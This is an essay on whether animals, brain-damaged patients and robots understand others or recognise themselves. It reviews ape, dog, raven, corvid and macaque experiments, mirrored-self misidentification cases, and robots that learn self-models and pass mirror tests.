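A chimpanzee that steals food only when a rival's back is turned may understand that the rival can't see the food, or it may have learned that rivals facing the other way don't react, without thinking about what they see. Psychologists call the second explanation behaviour-reading. Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk developed a general version of it, which *Chimpanzee minds* calls the behavioural abstraction hypothesis. On this view, chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour, predict what usually follows each, and act accordingly. Such a chimpanzee could do most of what one that understood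 others' mental states could do.

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, credits an animal with a theory of mind only if it has concepts such as "see" and "know" and uses them to predict and explain behaviour. She proposed an experiment, which Povinelli and Vonk later refined, to distinguish such an animal from one that only reads behaviour. The animal tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look alike from the outside except for the colour of their rims. It can see through one pair but not the other. It then meets two people, each wearing one pair, and can beg from either.

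The animal has never watched anyone else wear the goggles, so it can't have learned how people behave in them. To choose the person who can see, it has to rely on what happened when it wore them itself. The test is therefore particularly suitable for evaluating Gallup's hypothesis that animals understand others by drawing on their own experience.

Infants seem to pass a version of the test at 18 months, when some children first pass the mark test. In 2008 Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks let one group of infants try on ordinary blindfolds and another group trick blindfolds they could see through. An adult then put on a blindfold and turned towards a toy. Infants who had worn the trick blindfolds were more likely to follow her gaze.

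### Great apes

Chimpanzees failed an early version of the goggles test that used buckets with visors. In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) then tried two other designs at a sanctuary in Uganda. The first copied the infant study, with masks on handles in place of blindfolds. The 25 chimpanzees followed the experimenter's gaze on about 60 per cent of trials, whether they had experienced the mask as see-through or opaque. Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may follow gaze too automatically for this behaviour to show what they think another individual sees.

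In the second experiment, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from one of two boxes while a person sat on the other side. One box had an opaque lid and the other had a lid of fine black screen. The chimpanzees could see through the screen when the lids were raised. Once the lids were closed, both looked opaque from the chimpanzees' side, but the person could still see through the screen and pulled the food away if she saw a hand. The researchers therefore expected the chimpanzees to choose the opaque box.

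The chimpanzees did so on about 56 per cent of trials, significantly more than the 50 per cent expected by chance, and they did not improve with practice. The person faced the middle and looked down, so the chimpanzees could not use her posture as a cue. But the effect is tiny, between one and two extra correct choices in 24 trials.

The controls were also incomplete. When the person left the room, the chimpanzees no longer preferred the opaque box, which suggests that they had been hiding from her. However, the researchers ran this control only with an opaque lid and a plainly transparent one, so they did not test whether chimpanzees would avoid the screen lid when nobody was there.

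The best evidence from apes combines the goggles test with a test of false belief. In the usual false-belief test for children, a doll puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and another doll moves the marble to a box. Children are asked where the first doll will look for the marble, and most don't answer correctly until they are about four. Apes can't answer this question, but researchers can track where the apes look.

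Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tested whether apes expect others to act on false beliefs by showing them videos (*Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, 2016). In one, someone dressed as a gorilla hits a man, hides in one of two haystacks, moves to the other, and finally slips away while the man is gone. In another, the same character steals an object and hides it. Across the two videos, 29 apes looked at a hiding place when the man returned, and most of them looked first at the place where he would wrongly expect to find the character or the object. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, points out that the apes might only have learned that individuals search for things where they last saw them.

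In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues added a barrier to address this kind of explanation in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. They tested 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans, according to ZME Science's *Great apes can tap into other points of view to anticipate actions*. The apes first examined a real barrier. For one group it looked opaque from a distance but was see-through close up, and for the other it was opaque at any distance. All then watched the same video, in which a person goes behind the barrier while someone else moves an object.

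The apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque were more likely to expect the person to search in the wrong place. Kyoto University's *Apes are shown to rely on self-experience to anticipate others' actions* (2019) emphasises that both groups had seen the person behave in the same way. A rule based only on the person's behaviour could not explain the difference between the groups.

This is good evidence that apes apply what they learned from their own experience to someone else, but weaker evidence that they think about their own minds. An ape might learn that a barrier blocks sight, as it might learn that a wall blocks movement, and then apply this to anyone behind the barrier. Karg and colleagues acknowledge a similar explanation for their results with lids. On Gallup's account, the ape would also have to recall what it was like not to see, and infer that the person was in the same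 state.

In *Chimpanzees gesture to humans in mirrors* (2018), Robert Lurz, Krachun and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees would gesture to a person who could see them only in a mirror. Brooklyn College reports that the chimpanzees gestured only when the person could see them, even if she was not looking directly at them. Lurz suggests that they may have inferred this from their own experience of using mirrors to see things behind them. But if a person can see a chimpanzee's face in a mirror, the chimpanzee should also be able to see hers, so it might gesture because it sees a face looking at it, without working out how mirrors help people see.

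Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans all recognise themselves in mirrors, so these results support the claim that self-recognising animals can understand others. The results can't show whether self-recognition is necessary for understanding others. Testing gorillas would be more informative, since they are great apes but rarely recognise themselves.

### Dogs

Dogs fail mirror tests, and they also failed the most thorough goggles-type experiments so far. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues tested 92 pet dogs in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024). The dogs learned that one of two differently coloured tunnels contained a transparent screen and the other an opaque one. From their starting position, they could see the tunnels but not the screens.

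To check that the dogs remembered which tunnel had the transparent screen, an experimenter sat out of sight behind the tunnels and made chopping noises with a knife. Of the 32 dogs in the first experiment, 23 went first to the tunnel that would let them see her. But when she later looked through one of the tunnels towards a bucket, the dogs were no more likely to follow her gaze if the screen was transparent than if it was opaque. In a second experiment, they did not prefer to steal a forbidden treat where the opaque screen hid it from her.

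The dogs' failure fits Gallup's hypothesis, and forgetting doesn't explain it. But chimpanzees failed a gaze-following test too, so only the stealing test separates the two species, and the chimpanzees barely passed it. In many simpler experiments, dogs also respond to what people can see, for instance to whether a person's eyes are open. Lonardo and colleagues think these dogs may have been reacting to people's behaviour rather than understanding what they could see. If so, dogs are not a counterexample to Gallup's hypothesis, but their failure supports it only modestly.

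### Ravens and the peephole

Ravens hide food, and they steal food they have seen other ravens hide. When a rival is watching, a raven hides its food faster and tends to stay away from it afterwards. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, tested whether ravens do the same when they can't see a rival but a rival could see them.

The researchers used two rooms with windows between them. Each raven first hid food with the windows open, when it could see other ravens next door, and with the windows covered, when it could only hear them. The researchers then taught it to look through a peephole in a window cover. A person on the other side held up cheese and hid it while the raven watched, and the raven could then fetch it. One raven was afraid of the peepholes and dropped out.

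In the test, the windows were covered, one peephole was open and the room next door was empty, but a loudspeaker played raven sounds. The nine remaining ravens finished hiding their food more quickly than they had with the windows covered and the peepholes closed. All nine must have done so, because the statistic Bugnyar and colleagues report is the most extreme possible for nine birds. The ravens also returned less often to improve their hiding places. They had no rival's gaze to follow, and no raven had been on the other side of the peephole during training.

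A raven might have treated the peephole as a small open window, since it already knew that other ravens could watch it through those. But it had to learn that similarity by looking through the peephole, which is close to what Bugnyar and colleagues claim. A bigger difficulty is that a person next door called each raven's name through the open peephole during training, so the ravens may have learned that somebody on the other side of an open peephole pays attention to them.

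The recorded sounds are another problem. The researchers never played them with both peepholes closed, so the ravens might have hidden food quickly because they heard something odd. Bugnyar and colleagues note, however, that the ravens still went back to look at their hidden food about as often as before. The only thing they avoided was touching it, which would have shown a watcher where it was.

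Each peephole gave a view of only part of the room, but as a group the ravens did not reliably hide their food in the part that was out of view. They seem to have understood that someone could see through the peephole, but not exactly what was visible through it.

### Crows, magpies and ravens in front of mirrors

If Gallup is right, birds that use their own experience to judge what others can see should recognise themselves. Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues (2022), in *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species*, put red food colouring on the heads or throats of ten ravens, where the birds could see it only in a mirror. None of them passed the mark test. (Corvids are the family that includes crows, magpies, jays and ravens.)

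At least one bird apparently took part in both experiments. A female named Astrid, hatched in 2010 and kept at the same Austrian research station, appears in both papers. She seems to have guarded her food at the peephole and failed the mark test, so this dissociation does not depend only on comparing different birds. Five other birds in the mirror study hatched in the same year as most of the peephole ravens, so they may also have taken part in both.

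The results for other corvids, which Vanhooland and colleagues also collect, are mostly negative:

| Birds | Passed the mark test | Earlier time with a mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Magpies, original study | 2 of 5 | 4 hours |
| Magpies, replication | 0 of 8 | 4.5 hours |
| House crows, original study | 4 of 6 | 2 hours |
| House crows, replication | 0 of 5 | 4 hours |
| Ravens | 0 of 10 | about 4 hours |
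| Carrion crows | 0 of 12 | 64 hours |
| Clark's nutcrackers | 1 of 10 | about 37 hours |

Apart from the two original studies of magpies and house crows, only one of the 87 corvids reviewed passed the mark test. The house crow replication, *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test*, used larger stickers than the original, so the marks should not have been harder to see. It also added a mark that the crows could see without a mirror. Both original results may be real, but they are now weak evidence that any corvid species recognises itself.

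The ravens' failure could still be a false negative, because they had only about four hours with a mirror, much less than Gallup's chimpanzees needed. The carrion crows had far longer and did no better, but they are a different species. The house crow paper cites a study in which only 2 of 82 children in rural Kenya passed the mirror test, and nobody would conclude that the other 80 could not understand other people.

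A clear reflection may also look too much like a rival. In *Graded Mirror Self-Recognition by Clark's Nutcrackers*, Clary and Kelly (2016) found that nutcrackers hid less food in front of a clear mirror, as they do when another nutcracker is watching, but not in front of a blurry one. The hiding result alone could mean only that a blurry figure doesn't look like a bird, but in the mark test, most of the nutcrackers also directed more actions at the mark when the mirror was blurry. Ravens guard their food against rivals too, so a clear mirror might put them at the same disadvantage.

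If the ravens can't recognise themselves, then an animal without self-recognition can use its own experience to judge what others see, and Gallup's second claim is false. If they have a concept of themselves but do badly with mirrors, the deeper idea behind his hypothesis could still be true. In that case, however, the mark test would be a poor way to judge which species understand others, which is how Gallup uses it.

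### Macaques

The claim that animals without self-recognition don't understand others rested mainly on evidence from macaques, but later experiments have weakened it. In a 2005 study by Jonathan Flombaum and Laurie Santos, free-ranging rhesus macaques preferred to steal food from a person who could not see it. Monkeys had failed earlier tests in which they had to use people as helpful sources of information, but in this study they were competing for food. Karg and colleagues note that chimpanzees, too, are more skilful when they compete than when they cooperate.

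Macaques also compare well with apes on broader tests. When researchers gave 18 macaques and baboons a set of tests designed for apes, chimpanzees did better than the macaques on spatial understanding and tool use but on none of the social tasks. On Gallup's hypothesis, the chimpanzees should have had the advantage on the social tasks.

The evidence on false beliefs is less consistent. In a 2011 study, rhesus macaques seemed to expect a person to search where she had seen an object go, but seemed to have no expectation if the object had moved without her knowledge. But in 2020 Hayashi and colleagues found that macaques watching videos looked towards the place where someone with a false belief was about to search. Silencing part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex removed this tendency without impairing their ability to follow or remember a moving object. *When shapes are more than shapes*,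 a review, concludes that great apes and Old World monkeys, which include macaques, may reason about others in more sophisticated ways than by considering only their goals.

Behaviour-reading is much harder to rule out for macaques than for ravens, because the ravens had no rival to watch. A monkey that steals from someone facing away may respond only to which way that person is facing, and one that watches a video may expect people to search where an object was when they last faced it. None of these experiments required the monkeys to draw on their own experience of a barrier. Gallup could therefore accept all the results and say that macaques read behaviour while apes read minds.

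## People who lose their reflection but keep their self-knowledge

A raven or a macaque may fail the mark test only because it is bad at using mirrors. That explanation is less likely for a person who has used mirrors for decades and then begins to see a stranger in them. Neurologists call the belief that one's reflection is a stranger mirrored-self misidentification. Connors, Barnier and colleagues (2014), in *Using hypnosis to disrupt face processing*, put its frequency at about 2 to 7 per cent of people with Alzheimer's disease. It also occurs in schizophrenia and after strokes. Some patients treat the stranger as a companion, while others are deeply suspicious.

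These patients' statements suggest that they still know themselves well in other ways, but researchers have rarely tested this directly. If it is true, a person can lose mirror self-recognition and keep the rest of self-awareness.

### Two routes to the same belief

*Mirrored-self misidentification* (Breen, Caine and Coltheart, 2001) describes two men, FE and TH, in whom the delusion was an early and lasting symptom of dementia.

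FE believed that the man in the mirror was a stranger in his house. *Mirrors, Misidentification, and the Sense of the Self*, a philosophical paper, quotes a conversation in which Nora Breen stood beside him at a mirror and pointed to her own reflection. FE did not know who it was at first, but after some prompting he said it was her, remembered her name and agreed that he was looking at her reflection. When she pointed to his own reflection, he didn't know what to call the man, who "moves about freely with us" and made him feel a bit sick.

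Coltheart, Langdon and McKay report in *Delusional Belief* that TH, by contrast, treated a mirror as a window or a hole in the wall. When someone held an object over his shoulder, where he could see it only in the mirror, and asked him to touch it, he repeatedly reached into the mirror or around it.

| | FE | TH |
|---|---|---|
| Face processing | Impaired | Relatively intact |
| Understanding of mirrors | Apparently intact | Impaired |
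| Whom he saw in the mirror | A stranger | A stranger |

This is a double dissociation between two abilities that people use to recognise themselves in a mirror. Both men would presumably fail a mark test, and the result would not show which ability was missing. An animal with TH's difficulty could know what its own face looked like and still fail the test.

Mitchell's account of self-recognition does not easily explain FE's case. FE understood that the mirror showed Breen standing next to him, and he could presumably feel himself move whenever the stranger in the mirror moved. On Mitchell's account, that should have been enough for him to recognize himself. Perhaps dementia had also damaged his ability to match the movements he felt with those he saw, a problem that tests of face processing would not reveal.

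FE spoke of himself as "I" and had no doubt that he was a different person from the man in the mirror, so he had not lost all sense of who he was. Breen and her colleagues concentrated on how the two men processed faces and reflected space. They found that abilities depending on the left side of the brain were relatively intact, but this does not show how much the men knew about themselves. Neither man realised that his own perception had gone wrong, so both lacked an important piece of self-knowledge.

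### An odd perception and a failure to reject it

Coltheart and colleagues explain the delusion with two factors. The first is an abnormal experience that suggests the belief. The face FE saw in the mirror no longer matched his memory of his own face, just as a stranger's face would not. TH saw a man who seemed to be in a different room from him, which implied that the man was someone else. In both cases the belief, if true, would explain the experience.

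However, other people have the same experiences without the delusion. Many people with impaired face perception know whose reflection they are looking at. So do some people with mirror agnosia, the difficulty TH had, which *Mirror agnosia* first reported in four stroke patients. Coltheart and colleagues therefore propose a second factor, a failure to reject an implausible belief despite strong evidence against it.

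The evidence for this second factor is better in Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced someone close, such as a spouse. Most people sweat slightly more when they see a familiar face. In a 1997 study, five patients with the delusion did not, although they could identify every famous face they were shown. People with damage to a lower, central part of the frontal lobes also lack this response, yet they don't believe in impostors. The missing response may lead to the idea of an impostor, but something else must stop Capgras patients from dismissing it.

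Coltheart and colleagues link the second factor to damage in the right lateral prefrontal cortex. FE and TH both did badly on tests of the right side of the brain, but the tests could not locate the damage more precisely.

One objection is that a person who can't reject implausible beliefs should have many delusions, not just one. Coltheart and colleagues reply that the ability is only weakened. A patient can dismiss a passing odd idea, but he sees the stranger again whenever he looks in a mirror. They cite patients who insist that their own paralysed left arm belongs to someone else. Cold water in the left ear, which increases activity in the right side of the brain, can remove this delusion for some hours. This fits a weakened ability quite well, but it doesn't show what had gone wrong in FE and TH.

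*Mirrors, Misidentification, and the Sense of the Self* uses FE's case to argue against Gallup's view that self-recognition is an inference from a self-concept. It argues that because FE had a concept of himself and could reason, he had lost a perceptual skill that lets other people see themselves in a mirror without inferring anything. This is probably right about adults who are used to mirrors, but a chimpanzee that has never seen one still has to find out what it shows, and may need an inference to do so.

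The argument also leaves out the second factor. A face-blind woman may not recognise the face in the mirror either, but she can work out that it must be hers. Unlike FE, she knows that she is bad with faces and allows for it. The claim in *The Self Course* that face-blind people fail the mark test despite intact self-awareness seems too strong, because someone who knows she is looking in a mirror can wipe a mark off her nose without recognising the face.

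### Reproducing the delusion with hypnosis

Dementia damages many abilities at once, so it is hard to tell which loss causes the delusion. Researchers have therefore tried to produce the delusion in healthy people. Cox, Barnier and Langdon (2008) hypnotised 12 people and suggested that they would see a stranger in the mirror, that the mirror was a window, or that it was a window with a stranger behind it. Participants reported seeing a stranger, described how the stranger looked different from them and searched the room for the person. They maintained their belief when challenged.

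Connors and colleagues compared 22 people who responded strongly to hypnosis with 20 who hardly responded. They told half of each group that they would not recognise the person in the mirror, and the other half that they would not recognise anyone. All the weak responders recognised themselves. Among the strong responders, 9 of the 11 who heard the first suggestion and 5 of the 11 who heard the second did not recognise themselves.

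Of the 11 strong responders who heard the first suggestion, seven then failed to recognise themselves in a photograph, five in live video and three in a hand mirror. Everyone took the tests in the same order, so failures may have declined only because the suggestion was wearing off or because evidence against it was accumulating. All 11 recognised the hypnotist's reflection, as FE recognised Breen's, and all reached correctly for a ball they could see only in the mirror.

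Three participants said they had difficulty recognising themselves in the hand mirror but decided the face must be theirs because they were holding and controlling the mirror. Another participant, who was unsure at first, recognised himself when he saw the person move as he did. Both reasons fit Mitchell's account. One woman worked out that the reflection "had to be me" when the hypnotist appeared beside her, although it still didn't look like her.

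Hypnosis is a limited model of the illness. The researchers had more or less told participants what to report, and some may have tried to cooperate. The results show what this experience can be like for a healthy person, but they can't show that the same processes fail in dementia.

### Knowing one's personality without remembering one's life

The psychologist Stanley Klein and his colleagues have studied a different kind of self-knowledge, what people know about their own personality traits. This knowledge is closest to what DeGrazia calls narrative identity, but it does not require detailed memories of one's life.

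*Sameness and the self* describes D.B., a 79-year-old man whose brain had been short of oxygen after his heart stopped. He could not recall anything he had ever done. The researchers asked him twice how well various traits described him, and also asked the daughter he lived with to rate him. His answers were consistent, agreed with how others saw him, and were as good as those of healthy people his age.

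W.J., a student whom Klein's team tested five days after a head injury, had forgotten her first months at university but still described her personality accurately. As *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* notes, she could recall some events from more than a year before, so she may have based her answers on those. D.B., who had no such memories to use, is a better case.

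K.R., who had Alzheimer's disease, is the most relevant patient to compare with FE and TH. Klein, Cosmides and Costabile report in *Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia* that she had trouble retrieving even ordinary facts about the world but knew her own personality. However, she knew it only as it had been before the dementia changed her.

*Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* compares K.R. with K.C., who had lost his memory for events but could still learn about changes in his own personality. His general knowledge was largely intact, whereas K.R. had great difficulty adding to hers. Klein proposes that the mind stores summaries of a person's traits as general knowledge, separately from the events they came from. On this account, K.R. could still retrieve her old summaries but couldn't revise them.

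Amnesic patients might instead work out what they are like now through introspection. This might explain D.B.'s answers, but it explains K.R.'s poorly, because she should then have known what her present self was like.

Not everyone with amnesia keeps this knowledge intact. In *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023) tested S.G., who lost earlier memories when his brain was short of oxygen. He was less certain than other people about his own traits. People also usually remember words better after judging whether the words describe them, but S.G. did not. Memories of one's past may therefore support knowledge of one's traits, even if some people keep that knowledge without them.

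Klein and Gangi conclude from cases like these that the self is a set of related systems that can work independently. The evidence supports this for knowledge of one's own traits and memory for events. It doesn't yet show whether either can survive the loss of mirror self-recognition, because that would require giving the same patients both mirror tests and tests of trait knowledge or memory.

### Reflections and self-knowledge in the same patients

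*Persistence of Self in Individuals with Alzheimer's Disease* tested 78 people aged 66 to 103, a third with mild cognitive impairment, a third with moderate impairment and a third with none. Those with impairments talked less in an interview but referred to themselves at about the same rate as the others. They also recognised themselves in instant photographs as well as the others did, even when they had forgotten having their picture taken a few minutes earlier. The study comes close to testing for this dissociation, but self-recognition and self-reference both held up, and neither measures how accurately people know themselves.

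Other evidence suggests that mirror recognition and self-knowledge decline together. *Dementia with aphasia and mirror phenomenon* cites reports that patients' responses to their mirror images correlate strongly with their ability to identify themselves and with their scores on a general test of mental function. This may be because advanced dementia damages nearly all mental abilities. Researchers would have to compare patients at the same stage of dementia to find out whether mirror recognition and self-knowledge are linked beyond this general decline.

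In *Exploring the Neural Mechanisms of Mirrored-Self Misidentification in Alzheimer's Disease*, Sun, Chen and colleagues compared 13 patients who misidentified their reflections with 35 who did not. They found that the blood-brain barrier leaked more in several deep brain regions in the first group. If they had also asked the patients and their families to rate the patients' personalities, as Klein did, they could have tested the dissociation directly.

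### Recognising one's face but not one's failings

It is much easier to find people with the opposite pattern, who recognize their reflection but misjudge themselves. People with early Alzheimer's disease often overestimate their abilities, and Ruby, Collette and D'Argembeau (2009) note in *Perspective taking to assess self-personality* that carers report changes in patients' personalities more often than the patients do. Only a small share of people with the disease misidentify their reflections, so most of those who misjudge themselves must still recognize themselves in the mirror.

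The most thoroughly tested example is a man called R. In 1980, encephalitis destroyed about 90 per cent of his insula, 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex and much of his medial prefrontal cortex, three regions that various researchers had considered essential to self-awareness. It also left him with severe amnesia and no sense of smell or taste. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues tested him when he was 57 and reported the results in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula* (2012).

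An experimenter secretly rubbed black eye shadow on R's nose with a tissue. R showed no sign of noticing it for 15 minutes, but when he sat down at a mirror, he wiped it off and wondered aloud how it had got there. On two consecutive days, he sorted 32 photographs without error into those that included him and those that did not. When the researchers cropped the pictures to show only faces, he recognised himself in just 8 of 16, though he never mistook anyone else for himself.

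His sense of controlling his own movements seemed normal too. He moved a box on a screen with a mouse that sometimes stopped controlling it, and his estimates of how much control he had were similar to healthy people's. He also felt less ticklish when he tickled himself than when someone else did it.

His knowledge of his failings was much patchier. Blindfolded, he could not smell a lemon under his nose. Once he could see it, he said he could smell it, and explained that "sight makes things easier". When a researcher asked how he would react if told he had lost his sense of smell, he said he wouldn't believe it. Amnesia may explain why he never learned of the loss, but it can't explain this response to a failure that had happened moments before. Philippi and colleagues suggest that the illness destroyed the parts of the brain that normally register a missing smell.

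R knew his memory was bad, but he underestimated how bad it was. He also described himself as introverted, while his mother and sister found him outgoing. His family said he had been more reserved before his illness, so his self-image, like K.R.'s, seems to be out of date.

Philippi and colleagues describe R's metacognition as largely intact, mainly because he talked sensibly in a long interview. He could say what a self is and joke about a brain transplant. But judging one's own memory is a different skill from talking about the mind, and R's ratings of his memory suggest that he judged it rather badly. The researchers did not have him bet on his answers, a test that some macaques have taken, so in that respect we know less about his metacognition than about theirs.

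The case is good evidence that an adult can recognise himself and feel in control of his actions without most of the three damaged regions, but it does not show that these regions contribute nothing to self-awareness. *Executive Dysfunction and Reduced Self-Awareness in Patients With Neurological Disorders* mentions a patient who was persistently unaware of their condition after damage to the right anterior cingulate cortex. This is compatible with R's case, since R is also unaware of some of his deficits.

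R and FE do not form a double dissociation between mirror self-recognition and awareness of one's own failings, because FE was also unaware of his failings. He trusted his mistaken impression that he was seeing a stranger. The face-blind woman who works out that the reflection is hers is a better contrast with R because she knows about her deficit, while he is unaware of his. However, she can still use a mirror.

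### What an injury can show

R, K.R. and FE all grew up with ordinary human abilities and had used mirrors for years, so studying them avoids the main difficulty in comparing species. When such a person loses one ability and keeps another, the second can evidently continue without the first. Experiments that disrupt a monkey's confidence but not its memory have the same advantage and allow better control over where the damage is.

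But an adult may lose an ability and keep what it produced. K.R. must once have been able to learn what she was like, and her outdated description of herself may be all that remained of that ability. Similarly, someone who goes deaf at 50 can still speak, but this doesn't mean that a child who had never heard speech would learn to talk in the usual way. R's brain was intact until his twenties. Philippi and colleagues argue that if other regions later took over, the damaged ones were not necessary. That may be true of keeping self-awareness, but R could still have needed those regions to acquire it.

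Researchers need people who never had one of two abilities to find out whether the other can arise without it. Klein, Cosmides and colleagues describe R.J., an autistic person who had difficulty recalling events and learning common facts about animals, foods and objects, in *On the Acquisition of Knowledge About Personality Traits*. R.J. nevertheless developed accurate knowledge of his or her own personality. Poor memory for events evidently doesn't prevent people from learning about their own traits, but R.J. still had some memory for events, which may have been enough.

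People who are blind from birth never recognise themselves in mirrors, yet they come to know their own bodies, thoughts and characters. Self-awareness therefore does not require experience with mirrors. But they can recognise their own voices and the feel of their own faces, so they may well have whatever capacity lets sighted people recognise themselves in a mirror.

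## Robots that model or recognise themselves

Researchers know how a robot recognises its reflection because they wrote its program, whereas they can only infer from behaviour how a chimpanzee or a patient does it. Some robots have learned models of their own bodies, and a few have identified their reflections or reached for marks on their faces. None needed a concept of its own mind to do so, but their engineers supplied much of what an animal would have to work out for itself.

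### Learning a model of one's own body

Most robots rely on a description of their bodies written by engineers. A robot can instead move at random, record its sensor readings, and fit a model that predicts the result of each command. Roboticists call this a self-model. The robot can use this model to simulate a movement before making it.

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that learned how its parts fitted together, mainly from how its body tilted as it moved. After one random movement, its program generated 15 candidate models of the body. The program then looked for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, since the result would help to show which models were wrong. After 16 rounds, the robot used the best model to work out how to walk. When the researchers then removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found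 a new gait.

Lipson's later laboratory at Columbia University used cameras instead. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) surrounded a robot arm with five depth cameras and recorded its shape in 7,888 random positions. A neural network learned from these recordings to estimate how far any point in space would be from the arm's surface for any set of joint angles. The model was accurate to about 1 per cent of the workspace. The researchers then set 100 simulated tasks in which the arm had to touch a ball without hitting a block. The program produced 95 paths that it rated as safe, of which 92 were actually safe.

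The researchers then disconnected one motor, which left its joint stuck at 90 degrees. In another test, they lengthened the arm with a plastic stick. Each time, the arm stopped matching the model's predictions, and the program searched for the joint angles that best explained the camera images. If one joint came out at 90 degrees whatever the command, its motor was broken. If all the joints matched their commands, the arm had changed shape. The model adapted after 50 new examples and about eight minutes of training. The researchers had specified these two kinds of change in advance, so the program only had to distinguish between them.

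Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, modelled a four-jointed robot arm using only one ordinary camera and 12,000 small images. Their network learned to predict the arm's silhouette from its joint angles by comparing its predictions with the real silhouettes. Using this model, the arm traced a spiral and moved round obstacles. When the researchers fitted a bent part, the predictions became inaccurate, and retraining on new images corrected them. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, had already shown that a robot with 12 joints could learn to predict its movements using a first-person camera.

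The 2023 paper's method builds in the camera's position and the way the arm's first two joints rotate, so the paper's claim that the arm learns without prior knowledge of its mechanics is too strong. The researchers also painted the arm and gave it a plain background so that the program could pick it out. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tested the same method on cluttered and noisy images, and added a step to clean them up first.

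Hu and colleagues also measured error in the predicted images, not in the arm's real position. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, warn that a good fit to images doesn't show that a model has the mechanics right. Their own model also used some direct measurements of the arm tip's position. On a real arm with six joints, it predicted that position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated standard model.

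These self-models function as a body schema. The Columbia arm seems to meet Khvatov's standard for minimal self-related awareness in animals, because it accounts for its own shape when planning a path, even around new obstacles. If the arm is not minimally self-aware, then a body schema can meet that standard without such awareness.

### Finding its own body among others

In most of these experiments, the robot's body was the only one in view. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) points out that earlier work on self-models assumed the robot already knew which body was its own.

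In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a program the joint angles and heading of a humanoid robot, together with two outlines from a camera image. One outline was the robot's and the other belonged to a person or a second robot, but they did not tell the program which was which. It learned from the fact that the robot's posture at any moment fits one of the outlines from that moment but rarely fits an outline from another time.

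After training, the program correctly chose the robot's own outline in 99.69 per cent of images with a person and 99.50 per cent of simulated images with an identical robot. The second result is more informative, because the program could tell a robot from a person by shape alone. The program then used the outlines it had chosen to learn a three-dimensional model of the robot's body. Using this model, the robot moved its hand close enough to a target in 44 of 50 attempts. When the researchers swapped half the outlines, the overlap between the predicted and real body fell from 0.90 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match.

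The task was easier than it sounds because one of the two outlines was always the robot's own, so the program never had to reject both. The two robots' postures were also unrelated, so we don't know how well the program would do if one robot copied the other.

Lipson's laboratory has also looked for a "self" that was not designed into the robot. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, trained simulated robots to walk, turn on the spot and hop in a repeating cycle. In each robot's network, the largest group of artificial neurons that tended to be active together changed less between behaviours than the rest. Damaging this group also did more harm than damaging other groups. Robots that learned only to walk showed a much weaker division between this group and the rest. The researchers call the stable group a self because the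 robot's body is common to every task, but they don't claim it is self-reflective awareness.

However, gravity and the floor were also the same in every task. The researchers could test their interpretation by changing the robot's body but not the tasks, and checking whether the stable group changes more than it does when the tasks change.

### Robots in front of mirrors

The best-known robot mirror test used Nico, a humanoid with one working arm. In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) let Nico watch its own arm for four minutes without a mirror. It learned that its arm appeared to move 73 per cent of the time when its motors were running and 11 per cent when they were not. Inanimate objects appeared to move 2 per cent of the time, mostly because of errors in the robot's vision.

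Nico then compared three explanations for each object it saw: the object was Nico itself, another animate being or something inanimate. For each explanation, it multiplied together the probabilities of its successive observations. Movement while Nico's motors are running, for example, is about 36 times as likely if the object is Nico as if it is inanimate (0.73 divided by 0.02). People move too, but not in time with Nico's motors. In all 20 trials, Nico labelled its reflection "self" and one of the researchers "animate other", whether he was sitting almost still or juggling.

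Scassellati called the method "this dumb simple algorithm" in *I, robot*, a Yale Alumni Magazine article. *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*, by Gold and Scassellati, describes an earlier version that used the delay between an action and the movement that followed. That version made more mistakes when a person moved at the same time as the robot.

Nico did not take a mark test, and it had no model of its own appearance. The researchers had also built in the three categories, so Nico learned only how often to expect movement from each.

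In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) had a robot wave its arm at a mirror, with pauses of random length, and learn to predict where its moving hand would appear in the reflection. A second network, trained beforehand without a mirror, judged whether the movement in view was the kind the robot's own actions produce. The robot's estimate that it was seeing itself rose when the hand appeared where predicted and fell when it did not. The robot identified itself in all 100 runs, and rejected both a similar robot waving at different times and a person trying to copy it. The researchers acknowledge that a perfectly synchronised robot would fool it.

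Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Robot in the mirror*, programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to look for a mark on its face, which neither of the previous two robots did. A network learned from 800 images of Nao's reflection to predict how its face should look at each angle of the head. When someone stuck a Post-it note on the face, the program subtracted the predicted image from the camera image. It also allowed for how much each part of the image usually varied, because otherwise much of an ordinary face registered as unexpected. The program took the largest remaining patch to be the mark, and Nao reached for it. A second Nao with a very different face did the same after retraining.

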